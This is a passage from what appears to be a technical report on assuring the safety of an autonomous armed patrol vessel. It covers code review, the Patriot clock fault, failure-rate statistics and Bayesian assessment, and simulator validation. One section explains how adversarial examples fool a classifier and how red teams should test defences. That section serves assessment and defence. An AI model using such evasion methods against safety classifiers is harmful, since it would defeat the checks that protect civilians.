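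Fault injection is the technique most likely to expose the missing check. Engineers run the system, usually on a test bench, break something on purpose and record what happens. They might cut a cable, corrupt a message or flip a bit in memory. Here they could freeze the satellite position while the simulated vessel sails on at 10 knots. After ten minutes the vessel is about three kilometres from the position the interlock is using. If the interlock still releases shots, the engineers have found a serious hazard. But they can inject only the faults they think of, and they seldom have time to try many in combination.

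### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was defending the area, but a software fault kept it from firing at the missile. A reviewer could have found the fault by working through the code by hand.

The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. The computer worked with 24-bit numbers and cut the fraction off, which left it holding 209,715/2,097,152. That is too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the count stood at 3.6 million, so the clock was wrong by

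3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. After the radar detected an object, the software predicted where it should appear next and searched only there. Because the time was wrong, the software searched the wrong place, found nothing and treated the first detection as false.

The prediction depended on the interval between two readings, so most of the error would have cancelled if every part of the program had used the same wrong time. Robert Skeel, a numerical analyst, later explained that programmers had installed a more accurate conversion in some parts of the code but not in others. A careful reviewer should have noticed this inconsistency. A static tool that tracks rounding errors could also have flagged the conversion, since its error grows for as long as the clock runs. Measuring code coverage would not have revealed the fault,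 because the faulty line ran in every test. Fault injection would not have helped either, because no component had failed.

Two weeks before the Scud strike on Dhahran, Israeli users reported that the Patriot's accuracy declined after eight hours of continuous running, when the clock error was still under 0.03 seconds. The designers had expected crews to move the system every few hours and restart it. The Army wrote a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the strike.

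The calculation gives the clock error for any running time, but not the probability that a crew will leave the battery on for 100 hours or that a missile will arrive after they have done so. Those probabilities depend on the war. An analyst who had found the fault in 1990 could have called it dangerous and easy to fix without knowing how many people it would kill.

### Reading the code of a neural network

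Suppose the contact classifier consists of 500 lines of code and ten million weights (both figures are invented). The code multiplies the values from the camera and radar by weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. A reviewer can read the code in a morning and confirm that it does the arithmetic correctly. If the developers then retrained the network on data that labelled trawlers hostile, only the weights would change, so a second review of the code would not detect the error.

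Reading the weights does not help much, because no single weight stands for "trawler" or "gun on deck". Structural coverage fails because one picture of a boat can run nearly every line of code, so a test suite with only that picture could score close to 100 percent. Researchers have tried counting the artificial neurons that a test set activates instead, but a set that activates all of them may still contain no boat like those in the strait.

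Code analysis is still worth doing on the classifier because ordinary software surrounds the network. A reviewer may find that a programmer swapped the codes for "hostile" and "civilian", or that the onboard cameras deliver pictures at a different scale from the training pictures. These mistakes are as dangerous as any error the network might have learned, and much easier to correct. Engineers can also use fault injection, such as feeding the network a salt-smeared picture and checking which label it assigns, but they cannot safely extend the result to other pictures.

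The standard's definition of software covers computer data as well as instructions. On a natural reading this includes a model's weights, so a programme at index 1 has to analyse them, but the standard gives no method for doing so. *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (Demmick 2016), a briefing from the Navy's NOSSA, listed the lack of engineering guidance on safety analysis of AI software as a critical gap. Demmick also found no guidance on checking autonomous functions beyond the existing levels of rigor. *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts* (Schumeg 2022), written for the Army, said that level of rigor "requires adaptation" to the way developers build AI and that certifying training data would need new methods.

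### Fourteen tasks for AI

The most detailed adaptation comes from China Lake, the Navy's weapons research station in California. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) proposes 14 tasks across five stages of development: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code, and test and evaluation. Some tasks recur at several stages.

- Tasks 1 to 3 are the three extra columns from the sandbox study: developers score whether a function counts as AI, justify using AI for it, and justify its autonomy.
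- Tasks 4, 7 and 14 are discussions of good practice in development, data and algorithms, which the team must document.
- Tasks 5, 6, 8 and 9 concern the data. Developers rank the attributes that ought to matter for each class, check which of them sensors will supply on a mission, set test data aside at random before any developer uses them, and tabulate missing or scarce examples.
- Tasks 10 to 12 measure the trained component's errors on data.
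- Task 13 is the subsystem hazard analysis.

Experts might rank speed and hull shape as the most important attributes for recognising an attack craft, and paint as far less important. If nearly all the attack craft in the training pictures are grey and nearly all the trawlers are blue, a reviewer could use this ranking to justify rejecting the data before anyone trains a network on them. The ranking does not show what the network learns from the data once it is trained.

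Nagy also sets five levels of confidence, based on how much of the work a team does. They run, a little oddly, from "highly confident" through "most confident" down to "minimally confident". They closely parallel the criticality index. The second level drops the code stage and the third also drops algorithm design, just as index 2 drops code analysis and index 3 also drops design analysis. At the bottom level a team does only tasks 1 to 4, so it has written its justifications and held a discussion but measured nothing, which seems too little to justify even minimal confidence.

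The proposal usefully moves effort from the code to the data, where a classifier's behaviour comes from. Its weakness is that many of the tasks are questions that developers discuss and answer themselves. "How do you know if the quality and quantity of Training Data is sufficient?" is the right question, but developers can write a page in reply without knowing whether their data is sufficient. Nagy reports no trial showing that teams that did all 14 tasks built safer components than teams that did not.

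### Giving a function less autonomy

When reviewers cannot examine a function well enough, they can ask the designers to reduce its autonomy. Miller and Nagy proposed interdependence analysis for this purpose, a method from research on teamwork between people and robots. Designers break a job into subtasks, record who or what performs each one, and ask who else could help or check. They then ask whether the helper can see what the performer is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it. If a person or a simpler device could check a function that reviewers cannot examine, Miller and Nagy would lower its autonomy. Two of the 14 tasks also encourage designers to limit autonomy. Task 3 requires a reason for the level of autonomy, and task 4 includes asking whether a human operator could enter the loop.

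On the patrol vessel, reviewers cannot examine the function that chooses targets, which is part of the planner. The designers could have the planner propose a target and wait for the operator to confirm it. If they also added the redundant safeguards that category 3 requires, the planner would move from index 1 to index 2. However, waiting for confirmation would prevent the vessel from shooting while an enemy was jamming the radio link, and commanders may want an autonomous vessel for exactly that situation.

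The operator is also an effective check only if she can judge the target independently of the classifier. If her screen shows only the word "hostile" beside a dot, she has no way to tell whether the label is wrong. She needs the camera picture, enough time to look at it, and the skill to recognise a fishing boat. Without these, her presence lowers the index and the amount of analysis required but does not reduce the danger to the fishing boat. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence that operators catch wrong labels before accepting the lower category.

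### The software instruction of September 2026

The newest rules on military software cover how developers build and test it, but contain little about levels of rigor. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, applies to nearly all of the department's software. It exempts software funded by research and prototype budgets until that software enters acquisition or operational use. The software on an experimental patrol vessel could therefore be exempt during the vessel's first trials, but would come under the rules before the vessel joined the fleet.

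Under the instruction, teams must test continuously rather than leave testing until the end, and must record each finding and track it until it is fixed. Their evidence must include static analysis, analysis of the running program, secure-code reviews and fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds a program many malformed inputs. Automated tests supply only part of this evidence. Independent government testers must also hold periodic test events, though the instruction requires these for cyber security and does not mention hazards such as a wrong label.

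The rules on build integrity address the risk that the compiled program on the vessel doesn't match the source code that reviewers read. Someone could tamper with the program or install an old version by mistake. Components of the department must use an automated build process that protects the software from tampering and leaves a verifiable record of where each part came from. For the interlock, a reviewer could use this record to show that the program on the vessel comes from the code she approved, though it would not show that the code is correct.

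Developers may use AI to write code for the department, but they remain fully accountable for it. They must treat it as unverified input and give it the same or similar review and testing as code written by hand. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security. For example, if a coding assistant rewrote the interlock's boundary check, a person would have to approve the new version before it could be deployed. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the reviewer's attention, and an assistant can write code much faster than a person can carefully read it.

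For capabilities that use AI, teams must set measurable performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. The monitoring requirement addresses some officials' doubts, expressed to congressional auditors, about whether anyone would monitor their products. Teams must also keep a record of the models and significant data sets "used to generate or test software". This plainly covers a coding assistant. It is less clear whether it covers the images used to train the contact classifier, which would matter more to a safety reviewer.

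The instruction gives software safety one line in a list of eight subjects that requirements must address, and it does not include MIL-STD-882E among its references. A programme that follows the instruction will have better records and more tests, but it will still need the older standard to decide how deeply to analyse the interlock. Frequent releases also make that analysis harder to keep current, because if the developers retrain the classifier every month, findings about last month's weights do not describe the current network.

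### From defects to a risk level

When analysts find a defect, they can grade its risk without estimating a probability. An optional appendix to MIL-STD-882E gives example criteria based on how many safeguards remain between the defect and a death or severe injury. The risk is High with no independent interlock left, Serious with one interlock or human action, Medium with two, and Low with three. For example, a reviewer might find that the planner's call for fire remains active after the classifier has relabelled the contact as civilian. The interlock would not stop the shot, because it checks only where the shot will land. That leaves only the operator's override, so the risk is Serious, or High if the gun fires too quickly for her to react.

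This grading is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it assumes that the remaining barriers work and are independent, and it does not account for how often a defect is triggered. Two defects can both be graded Serious even if one is triggered every week and the other once in the vessel's life.

Reviewers also cannot work out the rate of wrong shots by counting defects. If, in a hypothetical case, they find and correct 12 defects in the interlock and a second team then finds none, the code may be free of defects, or the second team may have looked for the same kinds of mistake as the first. The reviewers have more reason for confidence than before, and they know that 12 possible causes of a wrong shot are gone. To estimate how many wrong shots to expect in 500 missions, they would also need to know how many causes remain and how often conditions at sea will trigger them.

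## Data tests, sea trials and failure rates

Testers can estimate how often a program goes wrong without knowing why it does. They give it inputs for which they already know the right answer, count its errors and divide by the number of inputs. They first test the contact classifier on stored recordings, because these are cheap to replay and a wrong label hurts nobody. Before training, the developers set some labelled recordings aside at random. Once the network is finished, the testers run it on those recordings and calculate the share of hostile contacts that it labels hostile (the detection rate) and the share of civilian contacts that it labels hostile (the false-alarm rate).

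Dividing the data into training and test sets is easier than counting how many separate boats it covers. A camera that films one trawler for a minute may produce more than a thousand pictures, but they are all evidence about the same trawler. If some of them end up in the training data and others in the test data, the network can score well by recognising a boat it has seen before. DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* (2023) lists data-quality measures for Army weapons, including uniqueness, the fraction of samples in a data set that are unique. That measure would catch exact copies, but perhaps not a thousand slightly different frames. The patrol vessel's testers should count boats instead of pictures, and should never split the recordings of one boat between training and testing.

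### Base rates

Suppose that in tests a classifier labels 95 percent of hostile contacts and 1 percent of civilian contacts as hostile (both figures are invented). If the vessel meets 10 hostile and 9,990 civilian contacts over its lifetime, the classifier will on average label 9.5 of the hostile contacts and 99.9 of the civilian ones as hostile. About 91 percent of these roughly 109 labels will be wrong.

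Testers can easily miss this if they use equal numbers of hostile and civilian boats. On 5,000 contacts of each kind, the same classifier would correctly label 4,750 as hostile and mislabel 50 civilian boats as hostile, so only about 1 percent of its hostile labels would be wrong. Its detection and false-alarm rates have not changed, but the base rate, the share of contacts that are hostile, has.

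If *h* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of hostile labels that are correct is

*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

With *h* at one in a thousand, the share of hostile labels that are correct depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, *f*. Perfect detection would raise the number of hostile boats correctly labelled only from 9.5 to 10. The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 1,000 to make half the hostile labels correct, and to about one in 10,000 to make nine in ten correct. Requiring three hostile labels in a row would still leave about 81 civilian boats wrongly labelled, at the repeat rate assumed in the hazard analysis.

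Developers often summarise a classifier with a curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold for a "hostile" label changes, or with the area under that curve. Neither depends on the base rate, so both can look excellent when most of the classifier's hostile labels are wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such summaries can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other, and point to curves that show the share of positive labels that are correct. Reviewers of the patrol vessel should ask for that share, calculated for the traffic in the strait.

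### Averages that hide a rare class

An overall error rate can also hide a kind of boat that the classifier nearly always gets wrong. Kroll and Berzins give the hypothetical example of a surveillance system that looks for periscopes. Its data contain far more pictures of empty ocean than of periscopes, so its overall error rate can be low even if it misses most of the periscopes. The same can happen with any classifier when one class is rare in the data. Nobody can collect many varied pictures of real enemy periscopes, and simulated ones may not resemble those that appear in a conflict.

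Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of the patrol vessel's 9,990 civilian contacts are refugee rafts, and that the classifier labels 60 of the rafts and 40 of the other civilian contacts hostile. The overall false-alarm rate is still 1 percent, but the rate is 60 percent for rafts and 0.4 percent for the other civilian contacts. A reviewer who saw only the overall rate would approve the vessel without knowing that its classifier labels most refugee rafts hostile.

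The remedy is disaggregated error analysis, in which testers work out the error rate separately for each group that matters. It also protects against comparisons that point the wrong way. In this invented example, engineers tested an old classifier mostly by day and its replacement mostly in the dark:

| | Errors by day | Errors in the dark | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 9 of 900 (1%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |
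| New classifier | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |

The new classifier performs better both by day and in the dark, but its overall error rate is more than three times as high because it was tested on more of the hard cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Kroll and Berzins point out that data have no natural division into groups, so somebody who knows the subject has to choose which ones to examine. Software cannot do this by itself. If nobody thinks of a group, its results stay hidden in the average. On the patrol vessel, a sailor or fisherman from the strait would choose the groups, knowing that rafts are common in summer and that crab boats carry long poles.

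Testers also need to check which features the network has learned to use. Kroll and Berzins retell a story, probably apocryphal, about an early program for telling Soviet tanks from others. Most pictures of Soviet tanks had been taken at night, so a program that recognised only darkness would have scored well. Testing it on pictures set aside at random wouldn't expose this fault, because most of the Soviet tanks in those pictures would also have been photographed at night. Testers would need daytime pictures of Soviet tanks to find it.

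### When the sea differs from the data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the test data and those in which the system operates. Kroll and Berzins give the hypothetical example of a targeting system tested on land in a temperate climate and then used by the fleet near deserts. The system would often encounter dust clouds, which were rare in the tests.

The classifier's error rate can rise without any change to the classifier if it is used in different conditions from those in the tests. In an invented example, its false-alarm rate is 0.5 percent in clear air and 20 percent in dust. If 2 percent of the test contacts appeared in dust, the testers would measure an overall rate of 0.89 percent. In a strait where 30 percent of contacts appear in dust, the rate would be 6.35 percent, and the expected number of civilian boats labelled hostile over the vessel's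 life would rise from 89 to 634. Testers who had recorded the two rates separately could have predicted this rise from a weather forecast, but not the effect of something absent from the data, such as a new type of ferry.

Kroll and Berzins cite evidence that these shifts matter, though their examples come from outside the Navy. When researchers rebuilt standard image tests with new pictures, leading networks performed poorly. Some learned programs that hospitals have used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, became less useful over the years in the same hospital or worked less well in a different one. Possible reasons include changes in staff and record-keeping. A classifier at sea faces both problems, since the boats in the strait change over time and the fleet may send the vessel to another strait.

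Some developers of naval cameras now treat an unsuitable environment as a hazard separate from malfunction. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) announces a talk by Rajiv Murali, a safety engineer at Thales UK, on an approach that uses STPA for malfunctions and a method from the car industry for equipment that works as designed but in the wrong conditions. The announcement contains no results, so it shows that the approach is planned but not whether it works.

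Monitoring the vessel in service has limits because the crew ashore often won't learn the right label for a contact. If the vessel passes a boat that it has labelled civilian, nobody boards the boat to check. If it drives a boat away, the crew cannot tell whether the boat would have attacked. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with cars, where a safe outcome after a computer brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the model used. A navy could pay people to review recordings and inspect a random sample of contacts, including those the classifier labelled harmless. This costs money every month, and Kroll and Berzins observe that organisations are tempted to cut back such checking because of the expense.

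### Clean missions and the rule of three

Sea trials test the real sensors in real weather, so they directly check the figures from stored data. For safety, the crew would lock the gun and count each call for fire on a civilian boat as a failure. Trials are good at finding frequent errors. In 60 missions the vessel would meet about 1,200 contacts, and with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent it should label about 12 civilian boats hostile. If it labels 76, the stored data lacked a condition such as the dust.

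They are worse at measuring detection, because at the base rate assumed here only one or two real attackers would appear in 60 missions, so testers must stage attacks. A classifier that detects only 95 percent of attackers would catch 59 staged attackers in a row less than one time in 20, so 59 straight successes are reasonable grounds for claiming a detection rate of at least 95 percent. But the people in the staged attack boats work for the same navy as the testers, and a real enemy may behave differently.

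Suppose now that the vessel completes 60 missions without any failure. To see how much this establishes, let *p* be the probability of failure on one mission, and assume that it is the same on every mission and that missions are independent. The probability of *n* clean missions is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, by the usual convention, is the one at which so clean a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

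(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. After 60 such missions, the bound is 5 percent per mission. A vessel with that failure rate would fail about 25 times in 500 missions, so the trials do not rule out a very dangerous vessel.

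The rule also applies to groups of contacts. If the trials include 20 rafts and the classifier gets them all right, its false-alarm rate on rafts could still be about 14 percent (3/*n* gives 15 percent, which is slightly too high for a sample this small). This limits disaggregated analysis, because every division of the data leaves fewer cases in each group.

Now suppose a commander wants the probability of any failure over the vessel's life to be below one in a thousand. Spread over 500 missions, that allows about two failures in a million missions. By the rule of three, the trials would need

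3 / 0.000002 = 1,500,000

clean missions. That is 3,000 vessel lifetimes, or about 410 years for ten vessels that each sail a mission every day. Lowering the standard doesn't bring the figure within reach. Even to show that the vessel will more likely than not finish its life without a failure, the Navy would need about 2,200 clean missions.

A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. In practice, the programme would correct the software after a failure, and the corrected version would have no test record. The same is true after retraining the classifier. The missions may also be less independent than the formula assumes. Sixty summer missions past the same fishing fleet are closer to a few long trials than to 60 separate ones.

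### The case against proving very low rates by testing

In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied similar arithmetic to aircraft computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

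Engineers make a program more reliable by fixing faults as they find them, but progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up early and those that remain are rare. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project this trend and estimate how reliable a program might become. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

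Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that each improvement in the reliability of a command and control system required proportionally more testing. After 40 failures, the total testing time was about 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

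Their best-known result concerns a program that has run for some time without failing. An observer who starts with no opinion about its failure rate should give it an even chance of running as long again. More generally, after a clean period *t*₀, the probability of a further clean period *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). If time is measured in missions rather than hours, the patrol vessel, after 60 clean missions, has an even chance of completing another 60 without failure and about an 11 percent chance (60/560) of completing another 500, a full service life. Starting with no opinion is a strong assumption, since most engineers would have some view of an armed vessel's reliability before sending it to sea, but a better figure requires evidence beyond the 60 missions.

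Car makers have far larger fleets than any navy, but they face the same limit. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to drive autonomous cars hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. In the simplest case, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of the study, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. Kalra and Paddock inferred that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence before the cars go on sale.

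These arguments are sound, but testing can still support some strong claims about software. What it can show depends on the claim, the confidence wanted and the number of tests someone can run. People sometimes stretch the arguments to rule out all such claims. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looking back after almost 20 years, complained that other writers credited them with fixed numerical limits that they had never set. The release interlock is a favourable case for testing. Suppose the planner calls for fire 100 times in the vessel's life (an invented figure) and the interlock is allowed a one in a thousand probability of failure over that life. The interlock may then fail on at most one call in 100,000. Showing this requires 300,000 clean tests, which a bench running ten a second would finish in a little over eight hours.

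The bench works for the interlock because a computer can check whether each answer is right. The test calls must still resemble those at sea, and an error in the program that checks the answers could make every result worthless. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had shifted the doubt in this way, from the number of tests to the trustworthiness of the test equipment. Nobody can write a checking program for "is this boat civilian?", so the same trick does not work for the classifier. (Simulated trials, in which the tester knows what each boat is, have their own problems.)

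### What prior evidence buys

Before a vessel sails, engineers have usually reviewed its code and tested its parts, and they may have built others like it. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the trial results. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the trials (the prior), then uses the results to calculate revised probabilities (the posterior).

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer this as a reply to Kalra and Paddock's RAND study of autonomous cars. They note that "95 percent confidence" means different things in the two approaches. In the classical approach behind the rule of three, it means that a system whose failure rate is above the bound would have passed the test at most 5 percent of the time. In the Bayesian approach, it means there is a 95 percent probability that the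 failure rate is below the bound, given the evidence and the prior. A commander who asks how sure the assessors are probably wants the Bayesian answer.

An assessor who must choose a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, will tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve. When the trials contain few or no failures, the shape of that curve can decide the result. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for a target failure rate ε and a probability θ that the system already meets it. Their method considers every prior that agrees with those two numbers, and with a floor below which no real system's failure rate could go, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give.

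For a clean record the worst case is simple. The system either just meets the target or is just worse than the claimed limit *p*. After *n* clean missions, the confidence that the failure rate is below *p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For the patrol vessel, let *p* be two in a million, as before, and let ε be a tenth of that. The number of clean missions needed for 95 percent confidence then depends on the assessor's prior confidence in the target:

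| Prior confidence (θ) | Clean missions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,640,000 |
| 80% | about 870,000 |
| 90% | about 415,000 |
| 94% | about 107,000 |
| 95% | none |

Prior evidence can remove the need for more than a million test missions, but the number left is one a navy might conceivably manage only if the assessor is almost 95 percent sure at the start. Sixty missions without a failure would raise a prior confidence of 90 percent to about 90.001 percent, so at this level of safety nearly all of the assessor's final confidence comes from evidence gathered before the trials.

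The method is more useful for modest claims. Suppose the Navy wants to show a failure rate below 1 percent per mission, and the assessor is 80 percent sure that the rate is below 0.1 percent. The formula then requires 173 missions without a failure, compared with 299 under the classical method.

To arrive at a prior such as 90 percent, Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini had shown in 1993 that such a record is weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor started with no opinion, the expected probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so nine successes support a prior of about 91 percent. They thought even this optimistic, because no one has a good measure of how similar two software projects are. An assessor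 would also find it hard to confirm that the nine earlier vessels succeeded, since establishing a failure rate of two in ten million for any of them would take far more missions than it ever sailed.

Priors are easiest to defend for small, conventional parts. Zhao and colleagues consider cars with a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle when the learned part goes wrong. The patrol vessel's interlock is similar, and a good record of analysis could justify strong confidence that it will prevent any shot outside the declared area. That record would not justify any confidence that the vessel will not fire on the trawler inside the area. Reviewers should check which unwanted event each prior concerns.

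Like the rule of three, the calculation also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that missions are independent. Zhao and colleagues accept this as an approximation for a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions, and provide a separate method for a changed vehicle or a new environment. For a warship, the approximation stops holding when a war begins, if not before, because operating conditions change.

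Poor records can spoil a Bayesian estimate too. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They found that even attempts to use such logs conservatively can produce dangerously optimistic claims. If the patrol vessel's log recorded only "four wrong labels in 50,000", an assessor could not tell whether four attackers got through or four fishing boats were nearly sunk. The log should record the type of each error, the software version and the conditions.

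### Opponents who choose the inputs

The discussion so far has treated contacts as random, but an enemy who studies the classifier can choose its inputs. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network give the wrong answer. The change is often too small for a person to notice.

A much simplified classifier shows how a network can resist a lot of random noise but be fooled by a small deliberate change. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of plus or minus one, adds up the results, and labels the boat hostile if the total passes a threshold. If random noise makes every pixel one shade lighter or darker, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about 100. If an opponent who knows the weights shifts every pixel by one shade in whichever direction pushes the total the way he wants, it moves by 10,000. The two altered pictures would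 look equally close to the original. Real networks are more complicated, and an enemy at sea must make the changes work through haze and at changing angles, usually without a copy of the weights.

A failure rate measured on random inputs is no guide to what an opponent can achieve. Suppose one in a million possible boat appearances makes the classifier label an attacker as civilian. Random tests would almost never find that appearance, so testers could truthfully report a very low failure rate. An enemy who found it would paint all his boats that way, and the classifier would mislabel every one. He might also make a fishing boat look like an attacker so that the vessel fires on it, perhaps to embarrass the navy that sent the vessel. More random trials would not help, because the one-in-a-million figure is already correct for random inputs.

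This is partly an old problem. Kroll and Berzins compare adversarial examples with camouflage, spam and malware, all of which people design to get past a detector. Conventional software is also vulnerable, since a false satellite signal can make a correctly written interlock place the vessel in the wrong location. The Army slides separately define reliability under expected conditions, robustness to shifts in the data, and resilience to attacks. A safety report should not present a reliability figure as if it covered all three.

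In 2021, the Naval Postgraduate School project reviewed the published defences against adversarial examples. Berzins reported that none was viable, and that a single software toolbox already contained 50 ways of making such examples. The project's researchers developed their own defence, which they said outperformed all previously known methods, but they did not claim to have solved the problem. A year later, Kroll and Berzins wrote that a recent advance had helped but had not provided an insurmountable defence.

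Both statements are now too old to justify rejecting a defence published in 2025 or 2026, but the developers of a new defence still need to show that it works. Joseph Chapa's warning to Congress in September 2026 about small changes in input suggests that the weakness is still a practical concern, although his testimony did not measure how well any particular defence works.

Reviewers of the patrol vessel can ask for evidence about its own classifier. The useful test is an attack by a team that knows how the defence works and has time to adapt, since a defence that stops 50 known attacks may fail against one designed for it. The team should try its best disguises on real boats as well as on stored pictures. Any disguise that works reveals a weakness an enemy could use. If none works, reviewers know only that this team did not find a weakness with the time and knowledge of the network it had,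 and they should record those limits instead of converting the result into a percentage. A mathematical proof of robustness can show that no change below a stated size will fool the classifier, but an enemy who repaints a boat can make larger changes.

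## Building and validating a simulation environment

Ten patrol vessels would need about 410 years to sail the 1.5 million clean missions that the commander's limit requires. If a computer can simulate one mission in a minute (an invented figure), 1,000 computers could simulate that many in 25 hours. Testers can also simulate encounters that would be too dangerous to stage at sea, and they always know which boats are civilian because they placed every boat in the simulation. The results are useful only if the simulated strait resembles the real one in the ways that affect the unwanted event under study.

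### The parts of a simulator

A naval simulator advances in short steps of perhaps a tenth of a second. At each step it updates the sea, moves the vessels, calculates what the sensors would register and passes the result to the vessel's software. The software's commands to the rudder, engine and gun then affect the next step. Engineers have to simplify every part of this:

- **Sea and weather.** Programmers usually build the water surface by adding together many regular waves of different lengths and directions. The surface can have the right average wave height and still lack the steep breaking waves that hide a small boat.
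- **Vessel motion.** Equations turn the forces of water, wind, propeller and rudder into movement and rotation. Errors here change the vessel's stopping distance and the direction in which its gun points.
- **Sensors.** A full model calculates radar echoes and draws camera pictures. A cheaper one gives the software a list of boats with slightly wrong positions, which is enough to test the planner but not the classifier.
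- **Other traffic.** Simulated trawlers can follow recorded tracks or react to the patrol vessel. A recorded trawler holds its course even when the patrol vessel is about to ram it, so collision tests need traffic that reacts.
- **Opponents.** Somebody has to decide what the attackers know and what they will try.
- **Communications.** The simulator delays, drops or garbles messages between ship and shore, as jamming would.
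- **Operators.** Either a real person sits at a console or a program stands in for one. A program that always overrides after eight seconds will never misread the screen.

Oliver leads experimentation at NavyX, the Royal Navy's unit for trying out autonomous craft. In *Charting the Course*, Oliver warns against testing the decision software apart from the sensors that feed it, because controlled inputs may not resemble what the software receives at sea. Oliver also wants simulated runs in which sensors degrade or fail completely.

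### From pure simulation to live exercises

Engineers usually start by simulating every part, then replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages. Each stage can reveal faults that did not appear in the previous one.

| Stage | What is real | Faults that first become visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pure software simulation | Nothing; simplified models stand in for the vessel's programs | Flawed rules, such as a call for fire that survives an override |
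| Software in the loop | The programs that will go to sea, on ordinary computers | Coding errors, swapped labels, mismatched units |
| Hardware in the loop | The vessel's own computers, radios and gun controller, fed artificial signals | Overloaded processors, late messages, faulty connections |
| Live and simulated vessels together | The vessel at sea, with some simulated contacts | Effects of salt, vibration and real waves; unexpected handling |

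Pure simulation is cheap, and testers can use it before anyone has written the final code. But its model of the interlock is based on the design, so it cannot reveal a mistake a programmer makes later, such as adding the 200-metre safety margin instead of subtracting it. If testers ran the real software in the simulation, they would see shots landing outside the boundary.

The same stage could have exposed the Patriot's clock error at Dhahran, since 100 hours of operation would take two hours to simulate at 50 times normal speed. However, the program would have had to keep time with its own faulty conversion, because a simulator that supplied the correct time at every step would have hidden the error.

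Tests with the vessel's own hardware have to run at normal speed, so testers can complete far fewer missions, but they can see whether the computers keep up. In an invented example, the classifier needs 0.4 seconds per picture on the vessel's computer, many times longer than on the developers' machines. With 15 boats in view, each label is up to six seconds old, and in that time a boat closing at 20 knots moves about 60 metres. Real operators can join at any stage, and testers can observe their misunderstandings only when they take part.

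In a mixed exercise, engineers add simulated contacts to the data of a vessel at sea, for example a swarm of attack craft too large for the navy to stage. These contacts usually enter the system after the radar and camera, so the exercise does not test whether the sensors would have detected them. They also create a hazard, because nobody else on the water can see them. The vessel might turn away from a simulated ship into the path of a real one, so the safety crew needs an independent way to stop the vessel.

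Some researchers test on scale models after simulation and before full-size trials. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes model ships for this purpose and cautions that a controller's settings may not perform identically at full scale. Part of the reason is that a model's motions are quicker than a ship's. A 1:25 model meets waves and rolls five times as often as the full-size ship, so a half-second steering delay on the model corresponds to two and a half seconds on the ship.

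### Validation step by step

To validate a simulator, engineers compare it with the real world in five steps:

1. They choose the quantities that matter to the hazard. For collision, these include radar detection range, stopping distance and turning circle.
2. They decide how large an error they can accept, before they see any results.
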